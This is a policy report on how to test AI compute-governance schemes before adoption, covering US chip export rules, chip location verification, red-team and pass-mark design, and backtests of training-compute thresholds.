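# Testing Compute-Governance Schemes for AI Before They Are Adopted

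## Schemes for governing AI compute, and the case for testing them first

Compute governance tries to steer artificial intelligence by regulating access to computing power. "Compute" means both the processing used to train and run AI systems and the specialised chips that do it, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Governments already subsidise chip production, restrict chip sales to rival countries and pay for researchers' time on large machines. Other proposals go much further, such as tradable permits or chips that can verify their location. In this report, a "scheme" is any such set of rules together with the devices and institutions that carry it out.

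Testing a scheme means finding out, before it binds anyone, whether it would catch the conduct it targets and how much it would burden the people who comply. Officials can run a draft rule against past data, model it, rehearse it with people, hire attackers to try to defeat its hardware, or start with a small pilot.

### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the three technical inputs to an AI system, which are data, algorithms and compute. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost and without taking them away from anyone else.

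On their account, four properties follow. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and a developer can count operations. Its supply is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These properties let a regulator see who is building what, influence who gets to build, and enforce rules on those who do.

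The same paper acknowledges several weaknesses of compute governance. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute. Controls give people a reason to evade them, and monitoring can leak private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. The 19 authors disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable. They agree that some ideas are already in pilots while others still need basic research, and that subtle details of design and implementation could decide whether a policy does more good than harm. If so, endorsing compute governance in principle is not enough, and each scheme has to be examined individually.

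### Two units, and the main kinds of scheme

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers and regulators measure the compute used to train a model by the total number of FLOP. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the speed of the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), US export rules calculate TPP from the manufacturer's claims, as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (in trillions per second) times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a TPP of 15,832, or about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

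At its peak speed, one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 117,000 chip-days, or 1,170 chips for 100 days. Real runs need more because chips do not work at peak speed throughout. A FLOP limit applies to a piece of work, while a TPP limit applies to a stock of equipment, so a modest cluster that runs for long enough will pass any FLOP limit.

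A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies, such as reporting a training run or evaluating the model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate FLOP before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the algorithmic progress just mentioned lets later developers reach the same capability while staying below the threshold.

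Export licensing requires a seller to get a government's permission before sending chips abroad, and that permission can carry many conditions. A US rule on certain chips for China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped for end use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

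That screening, often called KYC for "know your customer", requires a seller or cloud provider to establish who its customer is and who owns it. Cloud providers matter here because a company can rent computing power without any chips crossing a border. Sastry and colleagues also discuss having cloud providers report large training runs. Both duties depend on the provider knowing who is behind a customer, which shell companies can hide.

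Permits and caps limit the total amount of compute. A regulator sets how much firms may collectively install or use, issues rights that add up to that amount, and lets firms trade them. A cap can also be physical, such as a limit on the networking between chips that would keep anyone from connecting enough of them for a very large run.

A required share obliges a firm to set aside a fraction of its compute for a stated use, such as safety research. The 50% limit in the January licence rule is also a ratio, but it compares two sets of shipments, so it can be checked against sales records. With a share for safety research, someone has to decide which jobs on a cluster count, and the firm running the jobs has a strong incentive to include doubtful ones.

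Devices on or around chips could check compliance directly. The basic building block is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity or state cryptographically. The chip signs a statement with a secret key, and a verifier with the matching public key can confirm that this particular chip produced the signature. A verifier can also check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a prompt reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require some kind of location check. More ambitious designs would let a regulator disable a chip remotely, or require several parties to consent before a risky training run can start.

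The last and least coercive kind of scheme is public allocation, in which a government buys or subsidises compute and gives access to researchers or firms outside the big technology companies. Nobody has to evade it, but it can still fail if the government pays for work that would have happened anyway or chooses recipients badly.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, issued the most sweeping compute scheme so far. The scheme came in the final days of the Biden administration and aimed to spread American AI technology to harmless users while keeping it from strategic competitors (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026).

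In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded as the rule came out, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described Chinese companies renting advanced chips from American cloud providers and from data centres abroad. He reckoned that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

BIS answered with a worldwide licence requirement and three tiers of countries. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, exports to a small group of low-risk destinations stayed mostly unrestricted, exports to 25 embargoed destinations were effectively barred, and buyers everywhere else could buy up to a limit. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A small buyer could buy up to 26.9 million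 TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Larger data-centre operators could apply for trusted status, which carried conditions on security and on where they placed their computing power.

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which has legal force before the agency has taken and answered public comments. This doesn't show how much analysis officials did beforehand. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS already required licences for advanced chips bound for China, for most of the Middle East and for companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. It also already had an authorisation for trusted data centres, which the new rule split into two classes. The country allocations were new, and would have been the hardest part of the scheme to learn about from existing practice.

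Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and those four months in effect tested whether the rule would be accepted. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports considerable pushback from US allies and AI industry leaders, though some AI companies publicly backed the rule. Days before the deadline, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) reports that the agency cited the burden on industry, the anger of partners reduced to "second-tier" status, and harm to innovation. Because the government had also changed, we cannot tell exactly how much these objections contributed to the decision.

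The formal rescission took another eighteen months and came in the remote-access rule of November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes that rule's statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The episode therefore gave no evidence about whether enforcing country limits would have slowed diversion, the movement of controlled chips to unauthorised places or users, though it gave plenty about who disliked the limits.

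### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The replacement rule targets rented compute. BIS released it in mid-November 2026, again as an interim final rule, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. The 60-day comment period ends on 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026).

Its central provision requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that share workloads count as one. If a data centre starts serving such companies only after the chips arrive, that change of use needs authorisation. Computing for a "commercial recommender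 system", such as an online shop's product suggestions, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

The rules rely mainly on customer checks. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's screening of its own customers, including who owns them, and must be able to show it to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not or cannot provide the information, the seller is legally presumed to have known of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt first. A second provision requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the supplier files monthly reports.

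This rule followed a long debate, mostly about law and policy. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not settle whether renting counted. Its older advice was that providing computing capacity as a cloud service fell outside the export regulations. In May 2025 it warned that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for military use. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes guidance of 31 May 2026 reminding exporters that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access, but the bill did not pass.

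Agencies consulted one another about the rule, but the process does not seem to have gone smoothly. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. The firm also doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, given that the agency had lobbied for a new law.

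Within about two weeks, lawyers reading the text for their clients had found several unclear points. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to the restricted companies need a licence within 90 days, but WilmerHale points out that BIS does not specifically define "significant" there or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. Katten noticed that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, whereas the rule itself exempts those systems. Comments may clear this up, but the 90 days, counted from 19 November, end on 17 February 2027, only about four weeks after comments close. Walking through the draft with a handful of data-centre operators would probably have raised the same questions while officials could still change the wording without burdening anyone.

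### What skipping a test can cost, and what testing can cost

Evasion is the drawback with the most precedent. According to an article in National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced chips as US controls on China tightened, and Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently rent them there. Its authors infer the cause of the rise in imports largely from the timing, and they suspect that smuggling accounted for some of it. Even so, a reviewer who asked how a barred company could still get computing power under the 2023 text would quickly have thought of renting. Asking the same question about the 2026 text reveals at least one possible route, because the rule as written does not cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States.

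The rule also burdens compliant users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for some chip designers, notably in Israel. The rule also tightens the conditions under which foundries may ship advanced chips, and designers there cannot qualify for one of the two exempt categories. A data centre with no Chinese customers must still document who owns its customers if it wants to buy American hardware.

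Trust is harder to measure and probably slower to recover. BIS now says its 2023 rule has always required a licence where a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, and it encourages firms in that position to report themselves. Some of them may have relied on the agency's earlier advice that its rules didn't cover computing services. Those that did will presumably trust its next guidance less, and so will governments that spent early 2025 adjusting to a tier system that was dropped before its compliance date.

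Testing also has drawbacks, most obviously delay. The gap between the two rules gives some idea of how long that delay could be. For eighteen months after May 2025, BIS neither enforced the Diffusion Rule nor had a replacement in force, and the renting continued. The people a control targets can use such a delay to build up capacity, whatever the reason for it.

Testing can also warn buyers that a limit is coming, which gives them time to import early, restructure their ownership or sign long leases. An interim final rule removes much of that opportunity, which is a legitimate reason to use one. But some tests reveal much more than others. Officials can privately compare a proposed limit with a list of known data centres in an afternoon, while a trial of customer checks at working cloud companies takes months and alerts those companies' customers to what is coming.

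## Turning a proposal into claims that a test could refute

People can argue for a long time about whether a compute scheme "works" without agreeing on what it would have to do. The dispute over the Chip Security Act is an example. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Both sides could be right, because Nvidia may be able to tell roughly where a willing customer keeps its chips but be unable to find chips that a smuggler has moved.

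An evaluator can make such a dispute testable in six steps:

1. Write down the chain of events that leads from the rule to its intended effect.
2. Split the chain into separate claims.
3. Name the evidence that would refute each claim.
4. Choose what to compare the scheme with, which will usually be the current rules.
5. State the budget and skill of the people who will try to evade it.
6. Fix the pass mark before anyone runs a test, because afterwards almost any result can look good enough to people who already support the scheme.

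### Writing out the chain

One example is a duty to verify the location of exported chips. An August 2025 amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have given the Commerce Secretary one year to require that advanced chips, before export, have a mechanism that "permits location verification". Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

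Supporters tend to describe a short chain. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, states that the Act would detect and prevent smuggling by requiring location mechanisms before export. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party goes further. As Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relates, the committee wants to stop the party from using American technology to speed up its AI work. At least five links lie between a chip's reply and that outcome:

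1. The chip answers when a server queries it.
2. The location estimate based on that answer is right.
3. Someone investigates when a chip turns up in the wrong place or stops answering.
4. Diversion falls.
5. The restricted party ends up with less compute.

Even a list this short exposes a gap. As Infobae points out, the Act would let officials see where chips are but not switch them off, so everything after the second link depends on people doing something. (Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which each chip would have to verify a licence before operating.)

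The wording of the duty also determines how far along the chain a test has to go. A mechanism meets the 2025 wording, "permits location verification", at the second link. A June 2026 amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) instead begins with an assessment of mechanisms that could reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip. Suppose a chip sits in its authorised data centre in Malaysia while a barred company uses it remotely without the necessary licence. A location check would satisfy the 2025 wording but miss the illegal access described in the 2026 amendment.

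### Four kinds of claim

A proposal's claims can be technical (the device measures correctly), behavioural (firms, including dishonest ones, respond as expected), administrative (the agency can run the scheme) or systemic (the risk falls). In the location example, the first two links are mainly technical, the third is administrative, the fourth is behavioural and the fifth is systemic.

Some claims are hard to sort because they are only partly technical. Whether a chip answers, for example, also depends on its owner. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* describes Nvidia's location feature as an optional software update that customers install. A smuggler would not install it. Some honest operators might not answer either, because they cut their data centres off from outside networks for security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms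 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that conflict among its open questions. The link should be split into "the chip can answer" and "the owner lets it answer", since engineers can test only the first on a bench.

Administrative claims are easy to overlook, and here they look weak. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. Nvidia now has its own tracking programme, but it has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

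The two sides disagree most about the systemic claim. Infobae reports that Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that known diversion was very small compared with the capacity China already has. If so, ending diversion altogether would change little. By contrast, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Neither statement settles the matter, because it depends on what share of all the compute available to Chinese developers comes from diverted chips, and no test of a location device will measure that.

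Renting complicates the last link further, even with the November rule on remote access in force. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia has told specialist AI cloud providers to limit Chinese clients to 49%. Every chip in such a provider's data centre could pass a location check even if nearly half the customers were Chinese.

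### What a successful demonstration supports

Engineers have shown that the first two links can hold under friendly conditions. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia privately showed its own version in late 2025. By 30 November 2026, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia then said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

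That is decent evidence that chips can respond at scale when their owners cooperate. The evidence that the location estimates are accurate is weaker. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) could place a rented chip only within a circle of radius 3,168 km, although this did rule out 9 of 11 decoy sites. None of these results bears on the last three links.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose smugglers divert 1,000 chips a year and location checks flag 95% of them. Investigators reach half of the flagged chips in time, which may be optimistic because the shell companies tend to disappear. In 40% of those cases, they recover the chip or stop the sale. The scheme then stops 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 19% of diversion, or 190 chips. If the restricted companies replace 60% of the lost compute by renting, their net loss is equivalent to 76 chips.

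Improving the device so that it flags 99% of diverted chips raises the figure from 76 to 79, while investigating every flag in time raises it to 152. This calculation leaves out deterrence. The true effect could be considerably larger if smugglers who expect to be flagged give up, but that is a claim about their behaviour and needs its own evidence.

### Naming the evidence against each claim

For each link, the evaluator should write down an observation that would make a reasonable supporter abandon the claim. For the first link, that observation could be that a noticeable share of chips in cooperating data centres fail to respond over the course of a month.

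The second link can fail in two ways. O'Gara and colleagues explain that slow replies make a chip's location less certain, and a regulator can respond by assuming the worst. Unusually fast replies are more dangerous, because they make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. The claim fails if testers can repeatedly make a chip in a prohibited country appear to be in a permitted one. It also fails if assuming the worst flags too many honest data centres with congested networks. O'Gara and colleagues also ask what accuracy is feasible near restricted countries, how to keep false alarms down, and whether the protocols would scale to millions of chips. Each question becomes a refutable claim once someone answers it with a number and a place, such as "in Malaysia, 95% of checks identify the right country".

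An evaluator can refute the administrative claim by showing that alarms arrive faster than staff close them.

The fourth link has a timing problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, but Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip that disappears between the port and the data centre never sends a reply from the wrong place. The scheme can catch such a chip only if a missing reply counts as an alarm, which requires someone to keep a register of which chips should report and by when. Diverted chips that raise no alarm within, say, 60 days of their due date would count against the claim.

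Some observations can't refute the claim that a scheme reduces smuggling. A fall in seizures after adoption could mean less smuggling or better hiding, and supporters and critics will each pick the reading they like. An independent measure, such as the price of smuggled chips, would help. Transformer mentions vendors openly selling banned chips at a market in Shenzhen, and if diversion fell, the price there should rise relative to the legal price elsewhere. This measure would be imperfect because prices also respond to demand, but the evaluator can at least commit to an interpretation in advance.

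The fifth claim fails if restricted companies gain as much compute from renting or domestic chips as they lose from reduced smuggling.

### Choosing the comparison and the adversary

The natural comparison for a scheme is the current rules as they will operate when it takes effect. For the location duty, this baseline changed in the autumn of 2026, when the remote-access rule arrived and Nvidia began requiring location checks from some overseas customers and promised site visits after delivery. A test that compared the Act with no tracking would credit the Act with finding chips that Nvidia's programme would have found anyway.

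A second comparison is with other ways of meeting the duty. According to Infobae, the bill would also accept inspections or sworn company statements. The evaluator should therefore ask whether spending money on chip signals would uncover more diversion than spending the same amount on inspectors.

Experts who picture different adversaries reach different conclusions about the same mechanism. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume a well-resourced state is trying to cheat on a treaty. They conclude that remote location checks probably need better chip security first, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Avellar and Grunewald consider export enforcement and think regulators could introduce such checks within about a year. I think these conclusions are compatible because they concern different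 adversaries.

Calling an adversary "sophisticated" is too vague to brief a team of testers. It is better to state the adversary's budget, which can be roughly estimated from the value of the trade. Republic World mentions US criminal cases against smuggling rings that allegedly tried to move more than $160 million of Nvidia chips. If smugglers spent 2% of that on evasion, they would have $3.2 million, so two testers with $50,000 and a fortnight would not be a fair stand-in. The brief should also list what the adversary can do. It might allow testers to rent private fibre, bribe a data-centre technician and take apart a few dozen chips, but not to tamper with the factory.

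An attack's cost per chip matters as well as its total budget. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the most elaborate physical attacks do not scale, because even a capable state could not economically probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. An attack that takes a month per chip might embarrass the manufacturer and still be useless to a smuggler with 10,000 chips.

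### Fixing the pass mark in advance

If testers discuss what detection rate is acceptable only after learning that a device caught 88% of staged diversions, 85% will seem like a sensible standard. It is better to derive the passing rate from what the later steps of the scheme require.

If 100,000 chips report once a month and the agency can investigate 50 false alarms a month, the false-alarm rate can be at most 50 / 100,000, or 0.05% per check. A 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a month. Grouping alarms by site would reduce the work, because a network fault tends to affect a whole data centre at once.

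The pass mark also determines how large the test must be. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, testers need about 6,000 checks without a single false alarm. This number is enough only if the checks are independent, and checks on chips that share a network connection are not. If testers stage ten diversions to measure the detection rate and the device catches all ten, they can rule out only rates below about 74% at the same confidence level.

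The pass mark need not require near-perfect detection. Avellar and Grunewald reasonably point out that an evadable method can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive. In that case, the pass mark could be a minimum cost, such as $5,000 per chip for the cheapest successful attack. The administrative mark might be that existing staff close 90% of alarms within 30 days. It also helps to set a lower mark, below which the scheme fails, and to agree to run a larger test if the result falls between the two. Evaluators who worry about tipping off evaders can have an outside party hold the marks until the test is over.

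### Matching claims to methods

The four kinds of claim need different methods. A backtest applies a proposed rule to past data. An agent-based model simulates many actors who follow stated rules. In a tabletop exercise, people play the parties in an invented situation. A red team is a group of testers hired to defeat a mechanism, and a pilot is a limited trial with real users, sites or chips.

| Kind of claim | In the location example | Methods able to test it | Weaker evidence |
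|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Chips answer and the estimate gives the right country | Bench tests, red-team attacks, a pilot on real networks | Vendor demonstrations, expert ratings |
| Behavioural | Owners keep the software running and smugglers do not simply switch routes | Experiments in which participants gain by cheating, a pilot with a comparison group | Tabletop exercises, agent-based models |
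| Administrative | Staff close alarms faster than new ones arrive | A pilot inside the agency, timed exercises on realistic cases | Backtests of the likely caseload, budget estimates |
| Systemic | Restricted companies have less compute | No direct test before adoption; backtests and models can narrow the range | Precedents from other fields |

A pilot can provide evidence about three of the four kinds of claim, but only if its design fits the claim. For example, a pilot with volunteers can show that the software runs on their networks, but not what a smuggler would do.

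### How experts made the published feasibility ratings

Policymakers checking whether a mechanism works will often find a rating before they find a test. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods in a table in their paper, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first published in August 2026. They rate three as highly effective (on-site inspections, random requests to send a chip back for examination, and delay-based location checks), five as "medium" and two as "low".

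A "high" rating means that a method is difficult to evade for all three adversaries in the paper: well-resourced buyers linked to a state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers that exist to supply restricted users. "Medium" means that a sophisticated actor can get around it. Delay-based checks are rated "high", yet the paper also describes how an evader could use private fibre to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, or take over the timing servers. The rating could still be correct if those attacks are too expensive to use in practice, but somebody would have to measure that, and the authors say that their ratings reflect their own judgment "rather than empirical testing".

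The paper's table also labels the return requests and the delay-based checks "novel", meaning nobody yet uses them in export enforcement or any other verification system. Two of the three top ratings are therefore predictions about methods with no operating record. The third method, on-site inspection, does have a record, but the paper describes a worrying case from it. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of equipment already smuggled to China. The paper sensibly recommends that inspectors check that equipment runs and look for tampered labels, but the "high" rating then depends on how well they do this.

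Ansari's taxonomy rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms as "speculative", "requires R&D", "near-term" or "currently deployable". This four-point scale is adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to track progress from a concept to a working system. Ansari rates software-based location tracking as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, while a hardware version with strong protection against tampering still requires R&D. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings come from one author's reading of the literature, without a formal survey of experts or an independent review.

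A readiness level mostly indicates whether someone can build the technology. Ansari rates power monitoring as currently deployable for coarse detection of AI training, but notes that no published study gives its false-positive rate. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and Ansari calls it deployable where the data centre cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads.

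Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier study by Brass and Aarne, so they don't independently confirm that location checks are feasible. They also take different cost figures from that study. Ansari reports less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Avellar and Grunewald report up to $1 million for firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

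An expert's rating of "high" is thus a hypothesis about what would happen if capable people tried to beat the mechanism. It can be well informed, and it is a good reason to test some mechanisms before others. To test the rating for delay-based checks, an evaluator could restate it as a claim that a red team with $3.2 million and six months cannot make more than 10 of 100 chips appear in the wrong country for 30 days. If the team did this with 40 chips, the rating would be wrong for an adversary with those resources.

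## Running a proposed rule against past data

Before anyone builds a device or recruits volunteers, an evaluator can backtest a draft rule by counting the past models or clusters it would have covered. One analyst with a spreadsheet can finish a first version in a few days. Backtests are good at showing how much a rule covers, and so how many cases an agency would have to handle, but they are a poor guide to how people would respond to the rule.

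### The steps

1. Assemble the past cases and save a dated copy of the data.
2. Decide, without looking at the rule, which cases it ought to catch.
3. Apply the rule to every case exactly as written.
4. Count the correct catches, the misses (cases the rule should have caught but didn't) and the needless catches.
5. Repeat the count with other limits and other dates.

The usual starting point for models is the database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that records the training compute of more than 3,000 AI systems. Epoch AI also publishes a list of over 500 computing clusters, which can be used to test rules written in terms of total processing performance (TPP). It matters which dated copy an analyst uses, because definitions change. One page of Epoch AI's documentation defines "frontier models" as those in the top 10 for training compute when they came out, while its download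 page says the top 5. Two analysts testing the same rule on "frontier models" could therefore get different results.

People tend to skip the independent standard in step 2. If the evaluator defines a worrying model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will score perfectly by definition, and the test will be uninformative. The standard has to be based on something other than training compute, such as results on tests for dangerous capabilities.

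Suppose an evaluator collects 60 models, 20 of which are worrying according to capability tests. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP flags 25 models, of which 16 are worrying. It therefore detects 16 of the 20 worrying models (80%) and needlessly flags 9 of the other 40, a false-alarm rate of 22.5%. Doubling the limit reduces the number of flagged models to 16, of which 12 are worrying. The false-alarm rate drops to 10%, but the detection rate falls to 60%. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

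Applying a rule as written can be difficult because small details of wording can change which models it covers. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2 at exactly 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether a threshold of 10²⁵ covers it depends on whether the wording is "at least" or "more than". The same list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time, so a rule that applies only on release would not yet have covered it. The list omits the many variants that developers make by training a large model further. Epoch AI's forecasting work likewise counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 from V3. A law that counted each variant separately would produce a much longer list.

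### How many models the thresholds catch

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and some other jurisdictions use 10²⁶. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU threshold, plus 22 that it thought were below it but could not confidently rule out. It searched recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

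Of the 33, 25 have a numerical estimate. The other eight, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are on the list because their performance and their developers' resources suggest training on that scale. Counting the 25 against different limits gives:

| Limit (FLOP) | Models with estimates at or above it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 16 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 |

The two models above 10²⁶ are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is marked "speculative". Raising the EU's limit to match California's would therefore have cut the number of known models covered by more than 90%, while doubling the EU's limit would have cut it by about a third.

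Changing the date has an even larger effect. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found only two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 at that scale in 2023. By May 2025 the total was at least 324. A regulator who set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to cover only the largest projects would have been supervising a large part of the industry within five years.

The same thing could happen to the 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. ("Notable" models are highly cited, state of the art, widely used, costly to train or historically important.) Epoch AI first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from spending, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the compute used for other models will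 be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been since 2010, and samples as many models from that distribution as it expects developers to publish.

The conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and the aggressive one has about 80. By 2030 the counts are 61 and 528. The gap is mostly due to spending on the largest cluster, which levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

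A threshold that moved with the frontier would cover far fewer models. In the median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. An agency with enough staff for a dozen reviews a year might prefer such a rule, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether a planned model will be covered.

### How the forecasts have fared

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI projected that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. That is a small error for this kind of extrapolation.

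In September 2026, a summary page from Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, barely above Grok-3. But the same page gave a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year for frontier training compute, which would have taken the largest run to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the 19 months after Grok-3. It seems most likely that the biggest developers have stopped releasing the details outsiders use to estimate compute, though growth may instead have slowed sharply, or the page may be out of date.

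This makes the forecast for the start of 2027 hard to score, even though it is almost due. The mid-2025 list had two models above 10²⁶, and a fair comparison with the forecast's 30 would require a newer count that includes models whose developers disclose little. Another 2025 forecast, running to 2028, used the same database as its main source, so agreement between the two would not independently confirm either. This second forecast's predictions begin in 2024, after its historical data ends, and an evaluator could at least score that first year against releases whose compute is reasonably well known.

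If officials can't tell how many models have exceeded a proposed limit, they can't use old forecasts to plan staffing. A simple remedy is to ask developers, in confidence, how many of their past models exceeded each proposed limit. The answers would improve the backtest even if the firms never disclosed an exact figure.

### How estimation error moves models across the line

When a developer publishes enough detail, training compute is simple to estimate. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

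The details are often missing. Epoch AI notes that some developers disclose only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. For the model above, 2 trillion tokens would mean 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold, while 15 trillion would put it well over.

When even less is known about a language model, Epoch AI infers its compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. To check this method, Epoch AI removed known models one at a time, or a family at a time, and estimated their compute from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

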